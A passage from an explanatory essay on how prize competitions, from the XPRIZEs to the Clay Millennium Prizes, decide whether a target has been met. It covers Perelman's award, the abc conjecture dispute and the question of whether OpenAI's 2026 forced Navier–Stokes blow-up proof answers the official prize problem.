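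Nobody could easily check whether a team had met the target, because there was no perfect genome to compare results with. Clifford Reid, the head of the sequencing company Complete Genomics, told Nature that "the technologies participating in the competition are the only technologies for judging the competition", according to the University of Haifa (2012). CASP's organisers face a similar difficulty when a prediction may be better than the experimental result. The foundation developed a protocol for scoring the entries, which it called the industry's first tool of its kind. But in May 2013, three months before the cancellation, Hunt, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) wrote in *REAPR* that methods to reliably assess the accuracy of genome sequences "are lacking".

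Later work also suggests that the field had not reached the standard in 2013. *Co-barcoded sequence reads from long DNA fragments*, by employees of Complete Genomics, reports fewer than 10 false single-letter differences per genome. That figure does not count the real differences that the method missed, and the company still described a complete and accurate "perfect genome" as something for the future. Goldfeder, Priest and colleagues (2016), in *Medical implications of technical accuracy in genome sequencing*, describe a public benchmark for one person's genome as recent. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* now provides a much better one, a sequence of both copies of one person's chromosomes that is free of detectable errors over 99.4 per cent of its length. Validating that one genome took at least four sequencing technologies, whereas the contest asked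 for 100 genomes in 30 days.

XPRIZE now states on its website that by 2013 the industry had "already exceeded those benchmarks", a stronger claim than Diamandis made at the time. The current page lists the benchmarks as 30 days, one error per million bases and $10,000 per genome, which combines the time and accuracy targets of 2011 with the cost target of 2006. An older XPRIZE page, *Outpaced by innovation*, gives the revised targets. The current page also presents the cancellation as an alternative to changing the targets, although the organisers had already changed them in 2011.

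### No winner on the Moon

The Google Lunar XPRIZE kept the same technical target for more than ten years but changed its deadline. Google and the XPRIZE Foundation announced the prize in September 2007. A privately funded team had to land a craft on the Moon, move at least 500 metres across the surface and send back video. The first team to succeed would get $20 million and the second $5 million, and the rest of the $30 million purse was for bonuses and milestones.

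The contest was due to end in 2014. News reports differ on how often the organisers extended it. WGBH's *Google's Space Race to the Moon Ends* (2018) counts two extensions, and Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One* counts at least three. Some changes altered what teams had to do by a given date, such as signing a launch contract, so the count depends on what one calls an extension. The last deadline was 31 March 2018, and the foundation had ruled out another, according to SpaceNews.

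In January 2018, with five of the original 29 teams left, XPRIZE announced that none would launch in time. It blamed the difficulty of raising money as well as technical and regulatory problems. It had paid out more than $6 million for milestones, and it reported that the teams and their parent companies had raised more than $300 million. That was ten times the purse, so most of it was raised for reasons other than winning the prize. Some of these companies would have raised money for lunar missions anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much funding the contest added.

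SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, crashed on the Moon in April 2019, and the foundation still gave it $1 million. Another finalist, Japan's Hakuto, became part of the company ispace, whose landers crashed in 2023 and 2025. Intuitive Machines made the first soft landing by a private company in February 2024, and Firefly Aerospace followed in March 2025 with a lander that stayed upright and completed its mission. Neither company had entered the contest, but NASA had paid both to deliver instruments. A customer who pays for deliveries can be more useful to a company than a prize paid only after a successful landing.

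The Royal Astronomical Society's *Race over, lots of winners* argues that the contest made a difference even though no team won. That is plausible for the finalists that went on to build landers. But the $20 million prize was much less than the cost of a mission, about $100 million for SpaceIL, and extending the deadline by a year or two would not have closed that gap.

### The medical tricorder

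The Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE, named after a hand-held scanner in Star Trek, began in 2012 with $10 million in prize money. Teams had to build a kit weighing less than five pounds (2.3 kilograms) that people could use at home, without a doctor, to diagnose 13 conditions and track five vital signs.

When the contest ended in April 2017, no team had met every requirement. The foundation reported that two teams had exceeded its standard for ease of use and come close on diagnosis. It paid them reduced awards: $2.6 million to Final Frontier Medical Devices, a small team led by an emergency doctor near Philadelphia and his brother, and $1 million to Dynamical Biomarkers Group, from Taiwan. The foundation put some of the remaining money towards further testing.

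A target that combines many requirements is harder to meet than it looks. If a device has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the standard for each condition, and the results are independent, its chance of reaching the standard for all 13 is 0.9^13, or about 25 per cent. Each condition a sponsor adds lowers the chance that anybody wins, even if the addition seems small. By giving reduced awards, XPRIZE recognised that a kit that falls slightly short on diagnosis may still be useful. But the awards also meant that news reports could call Final Frontier the winner even though it had not met the full criteria.

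### What researchers have found

The most detailed study of an XPRIZE is *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), by Fiona Murray, Scott Stern and colleagues. It covers the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for very efficient cars and produced winners. The researchers observed the contest, interviewed people involved and surveyed participants. They then compared what they found with what economists' theories assume about prizes and what policy documents recommend.

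They found three main differences. One was that writing the specifications was much more complex than theory assumes. In a typical model, the sponsor names one measurable goal, but this sponsor wanted cars that were efficient, clean, safe and attractive to buyers. The winning cars had to travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol, meet emissions limits, and have enough seats and range. Teams also had to show that they could build 10,000 cars a year.

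Teams could keep their intellectual property, and many wanted publicity and contacts as well as money. Economists, by contrast, often treat prizes as a substitute for patents, in which the sponsor pays for an invention that everyone can then use. Murray and colleagues also thought that theorists and policymakers had overlooked how hard it is to run a contest, including testing entries and settling problems that the rules did not cover.

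The study is good evidence that a sponsor can't expect to write complete criteria at the start and then stop managing the contest. That doesn't mean the sponsor should be free to change the criteria, because complicated criteria give teams more ways to lose out from changes, even as they give an organiser more reasons to make them. The study covers only one contest and has no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the prize caused anyone to build a better car than they would have built anyway. Three teams shared the $10 million in September 2010, and none of their cars went into mass production.

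An older series of prizes provides better evidence about cause and effect. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, 2012) studied the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. For part of that time, the society rotated its prizes among types of machine on a fixed schedule. This helps because a sponsor who chooses the subject freely may pick one that is already advancing, as happened with genome sequencing, and the prize then gets credit for progress that would have happened anyway. The study found that prizes attracted many more entrants and had some effect on patent quality, and that medals mattered more than money.

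CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed US government contests more recently in *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission*. It counted 607 federal prize competitions from 2020 to 2025 and examined 44 that involved data or AI in health and biology. These offered $24.6 million in total, an average of about $560,000 each, and several offered no money. CSET found that large cash prizes were not always necessary to attract good participants, which fits the result about medals.

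CSET also writes that failure is rare, but many of these contests asked for the best algorithm or dataset, and there is always a best entry. An XPRIZE can fail because it sets a fixed target that every team might miss. The review gives an example of a research group that moved into a new field because of a contest and stayed there. It doesn't compare participants with similar groups that never entered, so it can't measure how often contests cause such moves.

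### When should an organiser change the rules?

A sponsor who writes rules five or ten years ahead has to guess how fast a technology will improve. By 2011 the original cost target for sequencing genomes was no longer difficult to meet, and keeping it would have risked paying $10 million for something companies already sold. The Ansari organisers would have gained nothing by insisting that a test pilot carry two passengers.

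The argument for keeping the rules is that teams spend their money before the prize is awarded. If a team has a one in five chance of winning $10 million, entering is worth $2 million to it, leaving aside publicity and later sales. If the team also thinks there is a one in four chance that the organiser will cancel, entering is worth only $1.5 million, and a team that needs to spend $1.8 million won't enter. A cancellation also affects later contests, because their entrants will know about it.

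Extending a deadline gives every team the same extra time, but it helps the teams that are behind and can hurt one that paid more to be ready early. The extensions did little harm in the lunar contest because no team was ready by any of the deadlines. The foundation was right to keep the technical target the same, so that a team landing on the Moon in 2018 would have done what the organisers asked for in 2007.

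The best time to change a target is before teams have committed themselves, which is when the organisers of the Carbon Removal prize raised the tonnage. After that, it is fairer to use a fallback already in the rules. Under the genomics prize's rules, if neither entrant had met all the targets, the foundation could have made the smaller awards it had announced, or none if neither reached the standard in any category.

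The foundation was entitled to cancel the prize and had a reasonable case for doing so. Only two teams had entered, and the technology that the sponsors had offered money to speed up was already accelerating. But Venter had also wanted the prize to act as a "truth serum" for companies' claims about accuracy, and market competition could not replace that test. Even if both entrants had failed, the contest would have produced an independent measurement of how many errors their machines made.

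## How do the Millennium Prize rules decide that a problem is solved?

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. It pays only if a reputable journal has published a solution, at least two years have passed since then, mathematicians around the world accept it, and the institute agrees that it answers the official question. The prizes have no deadline, so they can't expire as the lunar XPRIZE did. A proof can't be checked by measurement, as a spaceship's altitude can, so the institute waits while other mathematicians look for mistakes. It has made one award so far, for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010.

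### The seven problems

Landon Clay, a Boston businessman, founded the institute in 1998 with Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard. Jaffe announced the problems in Paris on 24 May 2000, a century after Hilbert's lecture there.

| Problem | Question | Official description by |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Do the important zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line? | Enrico Bombieri |
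| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it always find one quickly? | Stephen Cook |
| Navier–Stokes | Do the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions, or can a solution blow up? | Charles Fefferman |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is a finite three-dimensional space without an edge always a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point? | John Milnor |
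| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes defined by polynomial equations always come from simpler shapes of the same kind? | Pierre Deligne |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Can one tell how many fractional solutions certain cubic equations have by counting solutions in remainder arithmetic? | Andrew Wiles |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Does the quantum theory behind the nuclear forces make mathematical sense, and must its lightest particle have mass? | Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten |

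According to Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, in *The Millennium Prize Problems*, the Clay Mathematics Institute had four aims: to record some of the hardest problems of the time, recognise historic achievements, show the public that mathematics still has open questions, and stress the value of working on the deepest ones. The institute restated most of these aims in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* in December 2026, after AI systems had produced proofs on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. It added that the problems were meant to deepen human understanding, and wrote that the principles behind its rules "remain valid".

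The original plan was to publish 50 problems and pick a few for prizes. Jaffe recounts in *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* that Wiles warned him an open competition would lead to mathematical politics, so the four scientific advisers chose the list privately. They agreed to prefer the simplest form of each question where that was sensible. For example, they chose the Poincaré conjecture over the broader geometrization conjecture, which describes all three-dimensional shapes and includes it as a special case.

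Different experts then wrote the official descriptions. Jaffe had planned for the advisers to check that all seven followed the same approach, but this review never took place. This matters because the institute judges a solution against the text of the description.

### From the journal to the committee

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its board adopted on 26 September 2018, requires a solver to first publish in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute. The journal must have a named editorial board, an editor who knows the field well enough to choose a referee, a published refereeing process, and a listing in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database. The institute keeps no list of approved journals and won't advise authors on where to submit. It can waive these conditions if experts it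 chooses say that a published solution is probably correct.

The institute refuses, with good reason, to look at solutions sent to it directly. Less than a year after the launch, it had received more than 600 letters, emails and manuscripts from people who thought they had solved at least one problem. Under the rule, journal editors have to screen such claims instead. Jaffe quotes one editor, David Goss of the Journal of Number Theory, as complaining in 2001 that he was at times getting almost more "crank stuff" than legitimate papers.

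Refereeing can also catch an expert's mistake. When Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a referee's questions exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired about a year later with Richard Taylor's help.

After publication, the solution must survive at least two years of "rigorous examination" by mathematicians worldwide and win general acceptance. The institute may look at how many independent researchers have discussed the solution in articles and books, how many conferences have covered it, what awards it has won, and any other evidence of consensus. It considers quality as well as number. Most of these signs measure attention more directly than agreement, since critics also write articles and attend conferences, so the institute can't just count them and has to find out what the specialists think.

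The solution must also completely answer the problem as the official description defines it. A paper on a closely related question doesn't qualify.

Once a solution has met these conditions, the institute decides whether it deserves detailed consideration. If so, the institute appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and makes its decision after they report. The committee has no deadline beyond "a reasonable time", and the institute doesn't have to follow its advice.

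### Counterexamples, credit and secrecy

A solver can win by settling P versus NP or Navier–Stokes in either direction. For the other problems, the institute will consider a counterexample but may decide that it does not resolve the problem. Suppose someone found a family of shapes that contradicted the Hodge conjecture, but mathematicians could save the conjecture by excluding that family. The finder might then get a small award from other funds, and the $1 million would stay on offer.

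The institute can give a prize to one person, split it among several solvers or their heirs, or give nothing. It promises to "pay special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier. If so, the institute may name the earlier work in the prize citation or include its author in the award.

The institute alone decides whether a solution is complete, whether mathematicians have accepted it, and what the rules mean. It may also change the rules, which use the phrase "sole discretion" ten times. Its deliberations are confidential for 50 years unless its boards agree to release them, and nobody whose solution it has evaluated is entitled to an explanation. Harrison complained of similar secrecy from the longitude commissioners, who he said would not give him their computations.

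Some discretion is hard to avoid, because no formula can determine when experts have been convinced. The reason for letting the institute refuse a prize without explanation is less clear. A short public statement would let mathematicians see whether the institute's doubts concerned the proof, its fit with the official problem description, or the division of credit.

### Perelman's three preprints

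In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked how someone living inside a three-dimensional space could tell whether it was a three-sphere, the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre in four dimensions. He proposed testing whether every loop can be drawn back to its starting point without leaving the space. This is always possible on the surface of a ball, but on a doughnut a loop can catch around the hole. Poincaré conjectured that, in three dimensions, only the sphere passes this test.

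Richard Hamilton, an American mathematician, opened a route to a proof in 1982. He let a shape change over time according to an equation called the Ricci flow:

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g gives the distances within the shape, and Ric(g) measures how it curves. The flow spreads curvature out much as heat spreads through a metal bar, so a lumpy shape tends to become rounder. Hamilton proved that if a shape passes the loop test and starts with positive curvature, it ends up almost perfectly round. Other shapes can develop singularities, where the curvature becomes infinite, for example when a thin neck pinches shut. Hamilton could not control all of these, and progress stalled.

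Grigori Perelman, of St Petersburg, overcame them in three papers that he posted online on 11 November 2002, 10 March 2003 and 17 July 2003. He introduced a quantity, which he called entropy, that can only increase as the shape flows, and used it to show that the singularities come in just a few kinds. He could then cut out the region around each one, cap the ends and restart the flow. This would fail if the cuts came after half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, because the process would never get past one second. Perelman proved that this can't happen. In the third paper he showed that a shape that passes the loop test disappears in a finite time, which is possible only if it was a sphere to begin with.

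Perelman kept his papers very brief and never submitted them to a journal. Metode, a Spanish science magazine, notes that they don't mention the Poincaré conjecture, although it follows from their results. Several teams therefore wrote out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes as they worked, finished a full version in May 2006 and published it in a refereed journal in 2008. They reported some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, but said his own methods could fix them all. John Morgan and Gang Tian posted a book-length account in July 2006.

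### How an unpublished proof won

The rules in force at the time also called for a refereed publication of worldwide repute, but they allowed "such other form" as the scientific advisers thought suitable. Jaffe wrote in 2006 that the founders had foreseen that an author might publish a proof himself or not write it out completely, and had left the decision to future advisers.

When the Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) announced the award on 18 March 2010, it did not say which publication had satisfied the rule. It wrote that the expositions, together with years of scrutiny by other mathematicians, had "provided the needed verification". Morgan and Tian's book had been in print since August 2007, so more than two years had passed whether the institute counted from the book or from the preprints. The institute had published the book itself, in its series with the American Mathematical Society,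 so the book would be a weak guarantee on its own, but Kleiner and Lott had separately reached the same verdict.

A committee of five, including Terence Tao and Simon Donaldson, recommended the award, and the scientific advisers agreed. The board of directors, which then consisted of three members of the Clay family, had the final say. The process took more than seven years from the first preprint.

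The institute was right to be flexible. It wanted referees so that proofs would be checked, and these papers had received far more checking than a journal would normally arrange. The current rules would still permit such an exception.

### The Cao–Zhu paper and Perelman's refusal

A third team caused a dispute about credit. In June 2006 the Asian Journal of Mathematics published "A Complete Proof of the Poincaré and Geometrization Conjectures", a paper of more than 300 pages by Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu. In the abstract, they called their proof the "crowning achievement" of Hamilton and Perelman's theory. Shing-Tung Yau, one of the journal's chief editors, had supervised Cao's doctorate and promoted the result in Beijing. That August, Sylvia Nasar and David Gruber reported in The New Yorker that one of Yau's colleagues had, at a press conference, given over 50 per cent of the credit to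 Hamilton, about 25 to Perelman and about 30 to the Chinese mathematicians, which adds up to more than 100. Yau objected strongly to how the article portrayed him.

Most specialists thought that Cao and Zhu had explained Perelman's proof rather than completed it. Readers noticed that one passage closely matched Kleiner and Lott's earlier notes. Cao and Zhu apologised, saying they had copied the material into their own notes years before and forgotten where it came from. In December 2006 they posted a revised version that credited the proof to Hamilton and Perelman in its title. Because their paper had appeared in a refereed journal and Perelman's had not, an institute that considered only journal publications could have credited the wrong people.

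Perelman decided to refuse the money on 1 July 2010, according to Physics Today's *Mathematician turns down $1 million prize for proving the Poincare conjecture* (2010). He had already turned down the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. He told the Russian news agency Interfax that he thought the organised mathematical community's decisions were unjust, and that Hamilton had contributed no less to the proof than he had.

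Perelman had a point. The rules already let the institute honour earlier work on which a solution crucially depended, and it is hard to think of a clearer example than Hamilton's work on the Ricci flow. In its press release, the institute called Hamilton the "driving force" behind the theory, but the one-sentence citation names only Perelman. Giving Perelman the whole prize was defensible, since Hamilton's programme had stalled and Perelman revived it. Leaving Hamilton out of the citation is harder to defend, because naming him there would have done no harm. Whether the advisers considered naming him may stay secret until about 2060.

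The institute later used the money to pay for a position in Paris for young mathematicians.

### Two claims that failed within days

On 6 August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, emailed colleagues a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P does not equal NP. Stephen Cook, who had written the official description of the problem, called it "a relatively serious claim", and the manuscript soon spread online. Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, was so sceptical that he promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the prize if the proof was correct.

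Deolalikar's argument concerned k-SAT, a puzzle in which you choose true or false for many variables to satisfy a long list of conditions. In some hard versions, the solutions form many clusters that lie far apart. Deolalikar argued that no problem with a fast algorithm could have solutions arranged in such a complicated way.

Dozens of researchers, including Tao, examined the manuscript on the blog of the computer scientist Richard Lipton. They soon found a way to test the argument without checking every page. In a similar puzzle called XORSAT, each condition specifies whether an odd or an even number of certain variables are true. Its solutions also form clusters, but a computer can solve it quickly with the method schoolchildren learn for simultaneous equations. An argument based on clusters alone would therefore wrongly imply that XORSAT is hard. By 12 August Neil Immerman, an expert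 in the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used, had identified a specific error. Deolalikar had simplified the logical description of fast algorithms so much that it no longer covered all of them. He promised a corrected version but never produced one that other experts accepted.

Michael Atiyah was a much more famous claimant. He had won both the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, and he had presented three of the seven problems at the Paris meeting in 2000. On 24 September 2018, aged 89, he told an audience in Heidelberg that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The written version was five pages long and depended on what he called the Todd function, T, which he said was a polynomial on any suitable region. He also gave it this property:

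T((1 + f)(1 + g)) = T(1 + f + g)

Readers raised objections online the same day, and the flaw is easy to check. The left side is T(1 + f + g + fg), so adding fg doesn't change T. For any complex numbers u and v, one can choose f and g so that 1 + f + g = u and fg = v − u. Then T(u) = T(v), so T is constant and can't carry any information about prime numbers. The mathematical physicist John Baez told Science that Atiyah had stacked one impressive claim on another without connecting them. Atiyah died the following January without supplying a proof that others could follow.

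The institute didn't have to rule on either claim because neither reached a journal. Other mathematicians found the faults in Deolalikar's argument in about six days and those in Atiyah's within hours. They could do this because both arguments had consequences that a specialist could test without accepting the whole theory. A long proof in unfamiliar mathematical language is much harder to check.

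### The abc conjecture

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totalling about 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory that is not on the Clay list. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. The radical is the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is 30. C is rarely so much larger than the radical. According to the conjecture, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many sums of this kind have c larger than the radical raised to that exponent.

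Mathematicians quickly found one problem. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces a September 2012 comment in which Vesselin Dimitrov, assuming two standard conjectures, gave an infinite family of apparent counterexamples to a theorem in the fourth paper. Mochizuki acknowledged an error and revised the theorem. The more serious dispute concerns Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified account of the idea. ("IUT" stands for inter-universal Teichmüller theory, his name for the whole framework.) A quantity called the height measures the size of a curve built from a, b and c. Mochizuki argues that the height h is equal to N times itself, for some large N, apart from a small error. If the error is at most E, then

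Nh − h ≤ E, so h ≤ E / (N − 1)

A limit on the height then gives a limit on c. To get N times the height, he raises numbers to the Nth power in one copy of a number system and joins the result to another copy. Raising numbers to a power preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25, while 2² + 3² is 13. The two copies therefore share multiplication but not addition, and he has to compare heights between them.

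Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that there was no proof. They argued that the comparison works only if all the copies use the same scale for measuring size, and that with consistent scales the inequality no longer gives any useful limit. On their account, N behaves like a change of units, as when a table's length goes from 2 to 200 because somebody switched from metres to centimetres. They thought small changes could not fix the problem.

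Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory. In his view, they had simplified it by treating separate copies as the same, when the argument depends on keeping them apart. He still held this view seven years later, and the contents list of his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) includes a section on "issues of identification". Scholze and Stix accept that the copies have different labels, but they don't see how labels alone could produce an inequality.

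The journal of Mochizuki's institute accepted his papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. He was its chief editor, though colleagues handled the papers without him. Frank Calegari, a number theorist, had complained in 2017 that abc was becoming a theorem in Kyoto while it was still a conjecture everywhere else, and that disagreement continued after publication.

If the abc conjecture had been a Millennium problem, Mochizuki's proof might have met the publication rule, since the journal has a named board and referees. The two-year waiting period would have ended in 2023. The conferences and many papers about his theory are also among the signs that the Clay Institute may consider. The proof would still have failed on general acceptance. That seems right, because nobody outside Mochizuki's circle has explained the disputed step in a way that convinces other specialists. By contrast, two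 separate teams had written out Perelman's whole argument within four years of his first preprint.

Mochizuki reasonably complains that mathematicians won't spend years on his papers until they trust the proof, and can't come to trust it without studying them. But he is partly responsible, because he invented much of his own vocabulary and has declined to lecture abroad. Perelman, by contrast, used the Ricci flow, which his readers already knew, and went to the United States to lecture on his work.

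Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona takes a third position. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he argues that the separate copies Mochizuki needs do exist, but that one of Mochizuki's theorems gives no way to exhibit them. Joshi says that his own theory fills this gap and includes Mochizuki's as a special case. Neither Mochizuki nor Scholze has accepted Joshi's version.

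### Can a proof checker settle it?

A formal proof in Lean could settle whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. In April 2026 Mochizuki reported that his group had begun one, in five planned stages. The first stage covers that disputed step, the second covers the proof of Theorem 3.11, and the rest cover the earlier papers, the theory beneath them and the final numerical estimates. The group was early in the first stage and had "skeletal" code for the end of the disputed step, but the code was not ready for release.

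Mochizuki wants the code mainly to explain the theory, since he considers the logic simple and already correct. His critics will want to inspect the assumptions. The group has split the disputed step by adding an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which is not in the published papers, and the existing code starts from that result. Lean can confirm that the corollary follows from it, but this will persuade nobody if the intermediate result already contains what Scholze and Stix dispute. The group would have to prove Theorem 3.11.5 from definitions that both sides accept.

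Mathematicians may have found another way to prove the abc conjecture. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved abc and many other results in number theory, working "heavily heavily" with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). Hunt (2026) reports in *Levent Alpöge* that the first release consisted of 41 Lean files that state the results, with placeholders where the proofs will go. The full proofs would settle whether abc is true, but not whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

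## Did OpenAI's proof answer the Navier–Stokes prize question?

OpenAI's proof of 8 September 2026 answered the official Navier–Stokes question, because the official description allows a solver to apply an outside force to the fluid. Most specialists wanted to know what the fluid does without one. OpenAI left that question open, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published an answer about ten weeks later. By then they were in a bitter dispute with OpenAI about the September result.

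### The equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. For a fluid that has constant density and can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity and p its pressure, and both vary with position and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The right side adds up the effects that can accelerate the parcel, which are differences in pressure, friction with the fluid next to it, and an external force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. Mathematicians call f the forcing. The number ν is the viscosity, which is higher for honey than for water. The second equation means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it.

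Viscosity smooths out differences in speed, while the term (u·∇)u can sharpen them. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or corners, can blow up despite viscosity. In a blow-up, the flow's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would show that the equations sometimes stop describing fluids.

Conservation of energy doesn't rule out a flow whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. If a whirl shrinks to half its width and doubles its speed, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its kinetic energy halves. The whirl could therefore repeat the step forever without running out of energy. If each step takes a quarter as long as the one before, infinitely many steps take only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 as long as the first. In two dimensions, the same step would leave the energy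 unchanged, and mathematicians have long known that smooth two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

### Four statements, any of which would do

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, in 2000. A solver has to prove one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | What the solver must prove |
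|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force the solver likes | For some starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth for ever |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force the solver likes | The same |

In A and C, the starting flow must die away quickly at large distances, and solutions count only if their total energy stays bounded. The force in C must also die away at large distances and over time. These conditions prevent anyone from winning with a fluid that starts with infinite energy.

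Fefferman wrote that he wanted to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". He let solvers ignore external forces when trying to prove that flows stay smooth, and choose a force when trying to prove that they break down.

A and C can therefore both be true. If A is false, some flow breaks down with no force, which makes C true because zero counts as a smooth force. But if C is true, A can be true or false. Elsewhere in the description, Fefferman does give the exact alternative, which is that either A and B hold or some smooth starting flow blows up without a force, but he didn't require a solver to settle it.

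A much simpler equation shows how both statements can hold. Suppose that a number x changes over time according to

dx/dt = x⁴ sin²(πx)

The right side is zero whenever x is a whole number, so a value that starts between 2 and 3 climbs towards 3 but never passes it. Every other starting value is limited in the same way, so no solution blows up. Adding a constant push of 1 to the right side keeps the value from stalling at a whole number, and it then gets from n to n + 1 in less than 1/n² units of time. If it starts at 1, it passes every whole number in less than 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 units, so it blows up. The counterparts of A and C are therefore both true for this equation.

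### What OpenAI's system proved

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C by showing that, for any positive viscosity, a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in finite time while the fluid's energy stays bounded. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time. The fluid also moves only within a limited region, so repeating the flow in neighbouring boxes proves D.

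One can easily find a force f that makes a given flow satisfy the equations, by putting the flow into the first equation and defining f as whatever is left over. But if the flow blows up, f normally does too, and then the example doesn't count. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms all become infinite but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards while it stretches along its axis. When the time left before the blow-up falls by a factor of 10,000, the vortex becomes 100 times narrower and slightly more than 100 times faster, and its energy falls to slightly more than a hundredth of what it was. Inside the vortex, the leftover force stays finite, but around the edge, where the vortex joins calmer fluid, the force would still become infinite. The construction therefore includes rings of small ripples around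 the edge. A tiny external push starts each ripple, which grows by drawing energy from neighbouring layers of fluid that move at different speeds. Each ripple carries momentum towards or away from the axis until viscosity damps it out, and together they carry just enough to cancel the infinite part of the force.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how it produced the proof. On 1 September, the company set groups of AI agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It gave statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents first showed, in about 50 hours, that the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity) can blow up without force. The company then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding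 agent Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start.

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, which is more than the prize is worth.

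The Lean check leaves little doubt about the logic. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If that is right, the check doesn't verify the written argument, but the formal theorem would still be proved. Mathematicians have also worked through the written argument. In late November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gave a self-contained version that replaces several stages of the original with simpler ones.

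### Is the force a loophole?

Two weeks after the announcement, Howlett wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the AI had exploited a loophole in how the question was framed. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told him that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem about the equations was not. Most experts had in mind a fluid that blows up through its own motion, without anyone stirring it in a carefully chosen way.

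Fefferman's reasoning about a similar issue supports them. Earlier researchers had found signs of blow-up in fluids inside a cylinder, but the prize problem doesn't allow walls. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that a fluid with a boundary might form a singularity only by interacting with the boundary, whereas without one "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". One could likewise argue that a fluid acted on by a force might form a singularity only because of the force. The Clay Mathematics Institute also once summed up the problem in one line as showing that the equations have unique, smooth solutions, although it referred readers to the official statement for details.

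But Fefferman put the force into C and D himself, and the text had been public for 26 years, so the option was not an unnoticed oversight, as "loophole" suggests. "I was thrilled that the problem was solved," he told Quanta. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid who had worked on forced blow-ups for years, told Howlett that including a force makes complete sense because every known fluid is subject to one. Fefferman could not have known in 2000 how much easier the option would make the problem.

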